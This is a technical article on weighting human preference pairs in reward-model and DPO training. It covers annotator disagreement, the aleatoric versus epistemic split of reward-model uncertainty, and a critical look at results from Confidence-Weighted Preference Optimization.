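# Annotator noise and reward-model uncertainty in per-pair confidence weights

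## Preference pairs, reward models and what a weight does

Per-pair confidence weighting is a technique for training language models on human judgements that are not equally trustworthy. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the recorded choice make up one preference pair. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs and train a model to reproduce the choices. A confidence weight is a number that sets how much one pair counts in that training.

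Developers ask for comparisons because people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one example from their survey, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the person comparing them preferred that answer.

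Procedures for collecting preference pairs differ. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and marked how strong the preference was. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yielded every pair it contained, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave 36.

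### From a choice to a loss

To learn from these choices, a developer needs an assumption about how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring the first response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

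Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons can show only the difference between scores, not their absolute level.

A reward model estimates the hidden scores. It is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of a next word. Write $m$ for the margin, the model's score for the first response minus its score for the second, and list the response that the person preferred first. The loss on that pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

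$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m).$$

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. It is almost zero when the margin is large and positive, and large when the margin is large and negative, meaning that the model scored the rejected response far above the chosen one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

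In the original procedure the reward model is an intermediate product. Developers next use reinforcement learning to change the language model itself, known as the policy, so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a frozen starting copy, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The policy that best solves the penalised problem satisfies

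$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x,$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With the preferred response again listed first, the margin becomes

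$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs by putting this margin into the same loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$. Only the source of the margin differs from reward-model training, so a weight acts on a pair in the same way in both methods.

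### What the weight multiplies

A per-pair weight $w_i$ multiplies the loss of pair $i$:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(-\log \sigma(m_i)\big).$$

Its effect shows most clearly in the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that a pair asks of the parameters $\theta$. For one pair,

$$\nabla_\theta\, w_i\,\ell(m_i) = -\,w_i\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla_\theta m_i.$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that would raise the margin. The middle factor, $\sigma(-m_i)$, is part of the loss even without added weights. It is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. At a margin of 3 it is about 0.05, so a pair that the model already gets right has little effect on the update. At a margin of −3 it is about 0.95. This factor changes throughout training as the margins change. Rafailov and colleagues also call it a weight, and they found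 that a version of their method without it could make the language model degenerate. A confidence weight multiplies this factor and expresses how far the developer trusts the pair.

The weight changes the strength of a pair's pull but not its direction. In the sum above, a pair with weight 2 counts as if it appeared twice, and a pair with weight one half counts as half an observation. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant mostly rescales the training step, so the weights matter mainly relative to one another. A pair with a low weight can still have a strong pull. For example, a pair with weight 0.2 and a margin of −3 pulls about four times as hard as a fully weighted pair with a margin of 3.

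Weights need not express confidence at all. Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss by the number of pairs in a ranking, because pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated and the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them all together. A pair from a nine-response ranking therefore counted for a thirty-sixth. A confidence weight proper appears in the work of Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, who train a small language model to score responses and then use it to label and weight the pairs for a larger one. If $\Delta$ is the small model's score for the response it prefers minus its score for the other, the weight is

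$$w = 2\big(\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\big).$$

Two equal scores give a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives about 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.91.

### Other things to do with a doubtful pair

A developer who distrusts a pair can also drop it, soften its label or change the margin in the loss. These methods train the model to do different things, although papers sometimes treat them as variants of one idea.

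Dropping some pairs and keeping the rest is the same as giving every pair a weight of 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues did this with the strength ratings from their interface, leaving out every comparison in which the worker had chosen the weakest available preference and weighting the others equally. Afzali and colleagues drop no pairs in their final method. A pair with a small weight can still change the model a little, whereas a dropped pair has no effect, however wrong the model is about it.

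Softening the label replaces the claim "the first response won" with "the first response wins with probability $1-\alpha$". Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, use this loss on pairs they judge ambiguous:

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big).$$

The pull on the margin is now $(1-\alpha) - \sigma(m)$, which is zero at $m = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$ and negative above that point. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the pair pulls the margin toward about 1.4 from either side. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it pulls the two scores together, so a soft label of one half teaches the model that the responses are equally good. With a weight near zero, the other pairs determine the margin instead.

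The remaining option changes the target margin. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m-\mu)$, and a positive $\mu$ keeps the gradient large until the preferred response leads by a larger margin than the ordinary loss requires. Wang and colleagues choose a larger $\mu$ for pairs where the average difference in score across several reward models is large. A doubtful pair gets a $\mu$ near zero, which gives it roughly the ordinary loss and so does little to reduce its influence.

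The table shows how strongly one pair pushes its own margin under each treatment, at three values of the current margin. A positive number means a push towards the response the person chose.

| Treatment | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weight 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, α = 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
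| Target margin, μ = 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares reward models trained with the ordinary loss, with a target margin, and with the loss multiplied by the strength of preference that annotators had stated. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the first two scored 91.5 and the third scored 92.7. A difference of about one point on one benchmark is modest evidence for weighting, but it suggests that the same information about preference strength can be more useful as a multiplier than as a margin.

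*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses "weight" in a different sense. It also gives each pair a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, but applies it inside the probability instead of to the loss. If $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded choice, the paper replaces it with $wp + (1-w)(1-p)$. A weight of one half then makes the pair uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses its label. When the weight multiplies the loss instead, one half halves the pair's gradient and 0 removes the pair.

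### How often people agree

All of these treatments respond to the fact that people asked to compare the same two responses often choose differently. Bai and colleagues compared the choices of Anthropic researchers with those of their crowd workers on about 320 pairs and found that they agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They described this as poor but suspected that the sample was unusually hard, since their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced OpenAI's training data and 77.3% among a second group who had produced none of it. *HREF* (2024), an evaluation with four annotators per pair, reports 67.0%.

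People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". There were only 75 comparisons, so the overall rate could easily be ten points off in either direction. Still, if one person's answers are this unstable over three days, differences in taste or values are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement between annotators.

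Some newer datasets report much better agreement. Most use a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more heavily, so their figures are not directly comparable with the percentages above. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 over 40,476 pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement. Such figures depend a good deal on which judgements the compilers keep. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the compilers kept only the three most concordant annotations for each sample and removed annotators they did not trust. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) revisited the same dataset with three to five annotators per pair, worked out which response each annotator preferred, and reported 0.389. The two calculations measure slightly different things, but selection probably explains much of the gap.

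As a rough guide, if all pairs were equally hard and annotators were interchangeable, 73% agreement would mean that one person's choice matches the majority view about 84% of the time, and 63% agreement would mean about 75%. But some pairs are harder than others. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability of each preference in four datasets. In one of them, PKU, most of the probabilities were close to one half, while in another, Skywork, most pairs had a clear winner. A separate number for each pair is appealing because an average disagreement rate does not identify which labels are doubtful, and the ordinary loss treats a near-even preference the same as a unanimous one.

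### Two pairs with the same weight

A pair's weight is often calculated from a model's margin. In one pair that Wang and colleagues print from Anthropic's data, a user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The recorded label favours the first. Ten reward models gave the pair an average margin of 0.0027, which the formula of Afzali and colleagues converts to a weight of about 0.001. Such a low weight seems reasonable, because people choosing between the two responses would probably split almost evenly.

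Suppose a tenant asks how long she has to contest an eviction notice. Both responses give the same number of days, but one counts from the date printed on the notice and the other from the day she received it. Every housing lawyer in her city would pick the same response. The reward model, however, learned from everyday conversations where this distinction never mattered, and it scores the two responses almost equally. If its margin is also 0.0027, the weight is again 0.001, and the label that could have taught the model the distinction has almost no effect on it.

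One pair can have a low weight because people would not answer consistently, and another because the model has seen too little data to predict an answer that people would agree on. The question is whether both pairs should get the same weight.

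## Two kinds of uncertainty about one comparison

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with two questions that can each be answered "head" or "tail": how a tossed coin will land, and what the Swahili word *kichwa* means. A person might give even odds on both, but only the second can be settled by looking it up. The running-routine pair resembles the coin toss, and the eviction pair resembles the unfamiliar word.

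Statisticians call the uncertainty about the coin aleatoric and the uncertainty about the word epistemic. For a preference pair, let $p^*$ be the true preference probability, the share of people who would prefer the first response in the population whose preferences the developer wants to learn. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the label that would remain even if we knew $p^*$. It is greatest when $p^*$ is one half and is zero when everyone agrees. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about $p^*$, which more data can reduce. A pair can have both. For example, if the evidence places $p^*$ between 0.6 and 0.9, we don't know its exact value, and if we did, we still couldn't predict every label.

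A single predicted probability cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a person who knows a coin is fair and a person who knows nothing about its bias both give heads a probability of one half. The usual calculation therefore starts from an ensemble, which is several reward models trained for the same task, for example from different random starting points.

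### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is. If the first response wins with probability $p$, the entropy of the label is

$$h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

With natural logarithms it runs from 0, when the outcome is certain, to $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ at $p = 0.5$.

Suppose that $K$ reward models give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, and that their average is $\bar p$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one model's prediction lies from the average:

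$$D(p_k \,\|\, \bar p) = p_k \log\frac{p_k}{\bar p} + (1-p_k)\log\frac{1-p_k}{1-\bar p}.$$

Writing each logarithm of a ratio as a difference of logarithms gives

$$D(p_k \,\|\, \bar p) = -h(p_k) - p_k\log\bar p - (1-p_k)\log(1-\bar p).$$

Now average over the models. The average of $p_k$ is $\bar p$, so the last two terms add up to $h(\bar p)$. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{h(\bar p)}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k h(p_k)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k D(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

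The expected entropy is the noise that each model predicts, averaged over the ensemble. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the mutual information between label and model as how much knowing the right model would reduce uncertainty about the label. It is zero only when every model predicts the same probability. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard reading, in which expected entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) had already used this split in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* to choose which pairwise preferences to ask about.

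The table works it out for four ensembles, with rounded figures.

| Predictions in the ensemble | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.05, half 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| All 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

When every model predicts 0.5, finding out which model is right would not help predict the label. When half predict 0.05 and half predict 0.95, each prediction is nearly certain, but the two halves favor opposite responses. Finding out which half is right would remove about 71% of the entropy. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so a weight calculated from the average would be the same.

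### Two tests

Expected entropy and mutual information are estimates made by models. Two experiments show what they ought to be estimating.

A developer can estimate the aleatoric part by asking many more people about the same pair. They must come from the same population and answer independently. The share who choose the first response estimates $p^*$, and the entropy of that share estimates the noise in a single label. Near an even split, ten answers leave a standard error of about 0.16, so they can hardly distinguish a near-tie from a pair that people would decide 70 to 30. A hundred answers reduce the error to 0.05. The extra answers reduce the epistemic uncertainty about that pair's $p^*$, but they do not make the next person's choice any less random.

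We can test for the epistemic part by training the ensemble on more relevant pairs and checking whether its predictions converge. Suppose that half of the models predict 0.05 for the eviction pair and half predict 0.95. After training on other lawyer-labelled housing disputes, all of them should move towards 0.95. On the running-routine pair, more conversations about exercise should leave a well-trained ensemble at 0.5. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) notes that further data will not help when uncertainty is mainly aleatoric. However, further data may also fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty if it is irrelevant. For example, a million more everyday conversations might leave the ensemble just as divided over the eviction notice.

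*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately, with methods similar to these tests. It takes several reward annotations for the same action and treats their spread as aleatoric uncertainty. It then trains several networks to estimate the action's long-run value and treats the spread of their estimates as epistemic uncertainty.

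The models can converge on a wrong answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish a shortage of data from a model family that cannot represent the truth, and more data fixes only the shortage. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, cannot represent cyclic preferences because it gives each response a single score. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. If each comparison is equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. With unlimited data, every model in the ensemble would predict 0.5, and the expected entropy would be 0.693, whereas the true entropy is 0.611.

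### Four hard cases

A near-tie, where neither label would be a mistake, is the clearest case of aleatoric uncertainty, although a model may not identify it as one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. An ensemble that has learned from thousands of similar pairs and consistently predicts 0.5 is in the same position. If its predictions for the same pair ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, there would also be epistemic uncertainty, even though the people and their preferences were unchanged.

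Suppose that 97% of people would prefer the first of two responses, but an annotator picks the second by mistake. The aleatoric uncertainty is low, at about 0.13 nats, because the next label is easy to predict. Relabelling would expose the error quickly, since nearly everyone else would choose the first response. A well-trained ensemble would also agree on the right answer, so both expected entropy and mutual information would be low. Neither quantity takes the recorded label into account, so a developer has to compare that label with the ensemble's prediction to detect the error.

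A contested pair is harder to classify. A user might ask for comments on the opening chapter of a first novel and get one response that is blunt about the weak dialogue and another that is encouraging. Half the annotators value candour and choose the blunt response 95% of the time, while the other half value encouragement and choose the blunt response 5% of the time. Across the population $p^*$ is 0.5, and relabelling gives the same even split as a near-tie. An ensemble trained on the pooled labels will also converge on 0.5, and its expected entropy will be 0.693.

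But if the model also learns which group each annotator belongs to, the entropy divides as in the second row of the table, with groups of people in place of groups of models. About 0.199 is noise within each group, and 0.495 is uncertainty that knowing the group would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the two kinds of uncertainty depend on the setting. Adding a feature to the input can separate cases that previously overlapped, which lowers the aleatoric part. It also tends to raise the epistemic part, because the model needs more data. Whether the disagreement over the novel counts as noise therefore depends on whether the developer wants one reward for everybody or a reward that can differ between users.

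Asking the same annotators again helps tell a contested pair from a near-tie. Most would repeat their earlier choice on a contested pair, whereas many would switch on a near-tie. The three-day study described earlier suggests that some switching is normal even when an annotator has a preference, so one repeat per person would give a rough answer at best.

Neither test detects a systematic error that annotators share. Suppose that the longer of two responses is padded and slightly inaccurate, and that 80% of annotators choose it because it looks thorough. A thousand more annotators from the same pool would choose it about 80% of the time, with a standard error of just over one percentage point. More training pairs from the pool would make the models agree on 0.8, so mutual information would fall towards zero and expected entropy would settle at 0.500. The models would correctly predict this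 pool's choices, but if the developer wanted to know which response careful readers would prefer, the prediction would be wrong and the entropy split would not reveal the error.

Finding such an error requires a different source of evidence, such as expert judgements or pairs matched for length. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, report a case involving an automatic judge, a language model that compares responses in place of a person. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that reports win rates with and without a correction for length. One small model, whose responses were about 9% longer than those of their own model, had the higher raw win rate, 11.9% to 11.0%. After the correction, it had the lower one, 11.1% to 11.7%. The standard errors are about half a point, so the order may have changed by chance, but collecting more verdicts from the uncorrected judge would only have confirmed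 its original ranking.

### Where a model places the randomness

The definitions concern labels, but reward models produce scores, and researchers differ on whether a score can itself be random. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, assumes that it cannot. It keeps the fixed scores of the Bradley–Terry model and treats the label as a Bernoulli draw with the resulting preference probability. All of the aleatoric uncertainty lies in this draw, and any uncertainty about the scores is epistemic by assumption. If several reward models score a response differently, a developer can therefore attribute the spread to a lack of knowledge. The drawback is that the margin alone determines the label noise. Two pairs with a true margin of 1 are treated as equally noisy, even if people answer one of them far more consistently.

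Mean–variance reward models relax this assumption. They predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward, and treat the reward behind each judgement as a random draw from that distribution. *RewardUQ* shows that this extra noise flattens the logistic curve, moving every pair closer to an even split as the noise grows. If the margin varies around 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the response with the higher average reward wins about 87% of the time, compared with 95% if the margin is fixed at 3. With a standard deviation of 10, it wins about 62% of the time.

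The labels of one pair are not enough to tell a steady margin of about 0.5 from a margin that averages 3 with a standard deviation of 10, because both give a preference probability of roughly 62%. Estimating the variance requires assumptions that connect different pairs, for instance that a response has the same variance in every comparison. If the noise is the same size for all responses, whether to place it in the scores or in the choice between them is partly a matter of convention. Houlsby and colleagues use a model that adds Gaussian noise of equal variance to each item's score and picks the item with the higher total. Averaging over the noise gives a preference probability that depends only on the difference between the two scores, much as in the Bradley–Terry model.

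Bayesian reward models can put both kinds of uncertainty inside the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) represent each response by random features, which are meant to capture ambiguity in human preferences. Random weights, shared by all responses, capture uncertainty about how much each feature should count. The reward is the weighted sum of the features, and the label is still a Bernoulli draw. The spread of a response's reward therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Across papers, "reward uncertainty" can mean purely epistemic uncertainty, purely aleatoric uncertainty or a mixture. The more-data test also helps here, because only the epistemic part should shrink as relevant comparisons accumulate.

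### When ignorance looks like noise

The main weakness of the entropy split is that it can classify a lack of knowledge as noise. Suppose a developer sets up twenty reward models, trains none of them, and finds that each gives almost the same score to every response. All twenty predict 0.5 for every pair, including the eviction pair. As in the top row of the table, expected entropy is 0.693 and mutual information is zero. On the standard reading, the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric and no data could reduce it, even though the ensemble has not been trained on any. Expected entropy averages the noise that the models predict, but an untrained model's prediction is no evidence about people. Mutual information measures disagreement between the models, so it doesn't detect a lack of knowledge when they all make the same prediction.

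Singhal and colleagues found something close to this in their experiments. Their method scores responses with twenty small networks on top of a shared language model. It drops pairs whose expected entropy exceeds 0.6, because they consider those pairs intrinsically ambiguous. A single network exceeds that threshold when its prediction is between 0.29 and 0.71. The researchers switched the filter off for the first eight rounds of training because randomly initialised networks require some labelled data first. The filter dropped far more pairs when they first switched it on than it did later, and by about round 30 it was dropping five to ten per round.

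A fixed, deterministic reward model labelled the preferences in these experiments. Relabelling a pair would never have changed its label, so by that test no pair had any aleatoric uncertainty. The filter removed only pairs that the networks had failed to separate, and the early peak reflects how little the networks had learned.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found a similar pattern outside preference learning. They trained classifiers on growing shares of image datasets, from 1% to 100%. The images were no clearer in the larger samples, so the estimated aleatoric uncertainty should not have fallen, but in three of four cases it started high and then fell. They also examined the belief in the last row of the table, which spreads $p^*$ evenly between 0 and 1, a standard way to represent knowing nothing about it.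 Under the split, 72% of that uncertainty counts as noise. Mutual information reaches its maximum only when half of the models predict 0 and half predict 1, and an ensemble in that state gives no probability to near-ties. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models better than it measures ignorance.

A different formula does not remove the problem. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance of the label instead of its entropy:

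$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac1K\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) + \frac1K\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

Unlike mutual information, this split treats equally wide spreads of predictions equally, wherever they are centred. But the evenly spread belief is still two-thirds aleatoric, and the untrained ensemble still has an epistemic part of zero, although the paper presents the split as free of the defects that Wimmer and colleagues identified.

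Another approach requires positive evidence before it classifies anything as noise. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, look at the labels of similar cases in the training data and check whether a prediction that clearly favours one answer could still explain them. The uncertainty is epistemic if clear predictions in both directions remain plausible, and aleatoric if the labels rule out both. On their scale from 0 to 1, epistemic uncertainty is 1 by definition when there are no similar examples. One label in each direction gives about 0.62 epistemic and 0.38 aleatoric, and ten in each direction give about 0.33 and 0.67. To use such a measure on free-form responses, a developer would have to decide which training pairs are similar enough to count. Everyday conversations that merely mention a date, for example, should not count as similar to the eviction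 pair.

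## Weights based on how strongly one model prefers a response

The simplest confidence weights use a single reward model, without an ensemble or a search for similar training pairs. A pair gets more weight the further the model's predicted probability lies from one half. A typical example is the weight $w = 2p - 1$ of Afzali and colleagues, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the response it prefers.

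Since $p = (1+w)/2$, the entropy of the predicted label is $h\big(\tfrac{1+w}{2}\big)$, which falls steadily from 0.693 at a weight of 0 to zero at a weight of 1. A weight of 0.46 corresponds to an entropy of 0.58, and a weight of 0.91 to an entropy of 0.19. Sorting a dataset by increasing weight therefore gives the same order as sorting it by decreasing entropy. Using the raw margin as the weight changes the spacing between weights but not the order.

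So the weight measures total predictive uncertainty, which mixes noise in the label with ignorance in the model. Better calibration would not separate them. Suppose that whenever a model gives the first response 60%, the first response does win 60% of the time. People might split 60–40 on every one of those pairs, which would leave the model nothing to learn. Or people might agree unanimously on each pair, favouring the first response in 60% of them and the second in the rest, while the model cannot tell which pairs are which. More training could then make every label predictable. The model is perfectly calibrated either way, and the weight is 0.2 either way. (Afzali and colleagues call their score well calibrated, but their argument shows only that it lies between 0 and 1.)

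Some researchers nevertheless call this quantity aleatoric. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for the entropy of a single process reward model, which judges each step in the solution to a maths problem. The name is technically consistent with the entropy split, because mutual information is always zero when the ensemble has only one model. The split therefore attributes all the entropy to noise, as it did for the twenty untrained models.

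When they select training data, they also apply the term "aleatoric" to the average prediction of an ensemble, and count a step as aleatorically uncertain if that average gives neither answer a probability of at least 95%. A stronger model then labels the solutions that contain such steps. There would be little reason to label these solutions if the uncertainty were really irreducible, but in their experiments, selecting on both the average and the spread of the predictions worked better than selecting on the spread alone. Whether a step in a calculation is correct is also rarely a matter of chance, so much of this "aleatoric" uncertainty was probably due to lack of training.

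### Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization

Afzali and colleagues tested their weight in a method called Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization. They start with a small language model, the weak annotator, which is either OPT-125M (125 million parameters) or Qwen2.5-0.5B (about 500 million). They replace its last layer with one that outputs a score and train the whole model with the Bradley–Terry loss, usually on 30% of the human-labelled pairs. The weak annotator then labels the remaining pairs, marking the response it scores higher as preferred, and these labels replace the human ones. They then train a larger model on these labels, multiplying each pair's loss by the weight.

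The label and the weight come from the same model. If the weak annotator is confidently wrong about a pair, the larger model is trained on a wrong label with a large weight, and no human label remains to contradict it.

The main experiments used three datasets, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons), TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and UltraFeedback (scored by GPT-4). Afzali and colleagues trained models of 13 and 14 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses, which made 18 comparisons in all. To evaluate each trained model, they measured how often a separate reward model scored its response higher than the response of the same model before preference training.

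The weighted method scored 69.1% on average over the 18 comparisons, compared with 65.8% for training on human labels for the same pairs and 65.7% for an earlier method that uses a weak annotator without weights. It beat the unweighted method in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The average gain is 3.3 to 3.4 percentage points, or about 5% in relative terms, which is the figure given in the paper. Each result comes from a single training run, and scores on different parts of the test set often varied by two to four points, so the average is more reliable than any one comparison.

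In other experiments, the weighted method with 30% of the human labels scored higher on average than ordinary DPO with all of them. The scores were 68.8 and 66.4 for a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, and 70.6 and 65.1 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper's most striking claim, that 20% of the labels are enough to beat the full set, is based on a score of 70.3 with 20% of the labels and 69.7 with all of them.

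It is hard to tell how much of this came from the weight, because the comparison changes the labels too. The earlier method trains its weak annotator differently, and on HH-RLHF its labels matched human choices only about 52% of the time, compared with about 64% for the annotators of Afzali and colleagues. The evaluation score also probably depends only weakly on label quality, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 81.4 on HH-RLHF after DPO on the earlier method's nearly random labels and 78.8 after DPO on human ones.

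Two experiments isolate the effect of the margin better. In the first, Afzali and colleagues kept the same weak labels but trained on only the 30% of pairs with the largest margins. Compared with training on all the pairs, this raised the average score from 66.7 to 70.0 for the OPT model and from 60.8 to 66.9 for the Qwen model. In the second, they compared their weight, which can fall to zero, with the plain probability $p$, which never falls below one half. The average score was 72.7 with their weight and 69.4 with $p$. Both results suggest that pairs with small margins contributed little or did harm when the weak annotator supplied the labels.

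They do not show why those pairs were unhelpful. The larger model learns little from a near-tie because either label would be acceptable. A pair that the weak annotator does not understand is unhelpful because its label is close to a guess. Downweighting improves training in both situations, but a human label could have been valuable only for the misunderstood pair.

No experiment in the paper separates annotator noise from reward-model uncertainty. The closest evidence is a set of examples in which the weak annotator disagreed with the human label. Some of the low-weight examples look like near-ties. In one, a user asks for good Pixar films, both responses recommend several, and the weight is 0.016. But one of the high-weight examples looks no clearer. A user wants to get away with not paying taxes, and one response is "You can download it from your browser" while the other points to a website.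 Neither printed response addresses the request, yet the weight is 0.9999.

In the paper, the 125-million-parameter annotator's agreement with human labels rose from 56.7% to 61.9% as the share of HH-RLHF used to train it rose from 10% to 30%, then stayed at about 62% up to a share of 50%. So at 10%, some of the uncertainty was certainly epistemic, meaning that more training data could reduce it. A simple extension would compare the weights on the same pairs before and after the extra training. Pairs whose weights rose would be ones where the uncertainty had been epistemic. Several people could then relabel the pairs whose weights stayed near zero, to see whether they were near-ties.

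In another experiment, Afzali and colleagues replaced the fixed dataset with new responses that the larger model generated throughout training. The weak annotator judged these responses, though it had learned only from the old ones. On HH-RLHF, the weighted method scored 55.1 and the unweighted one 56.3. On TL;DR, they scored 46.2 and 44.1. A reward model built for the purpose scored 85.3 on HH-RLHF and 66.9 on TL;DR. If the annotator's margins had shrunk reliably on the responses it could not judge, the weights should have limited the damage, but they made almost no difference.

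### Contested pairs with large margins

A model can give a pair a small margin even when everyone would agree on the answer, as in the eviction example. It also sometimes gives a large margin to a pair that divides people. *Diverging Preferences* measured this using two datasets that keep each annotator's answer. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators chose opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are diverging.

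Most of these disagreements do not look like mistakes. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models, starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One version learned from the majority vote on each pair and another from every individual label. The paper reports the average probability that a model gave to the response it preferred. Because the weight of Afzali and colleagues is a linear function of that probability, the averages convert directly into average weights:

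| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Diverging | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Diverging, strong preferences on both sides | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The margin carries some information about ties, which get lower weights than clear wins in every column. On MultiPref, however, it barely distinguishes pairs on which annotators diverge from pairs on which they agree. On HelpSteer2, diverging pairs get slightly lower weights, as they should.

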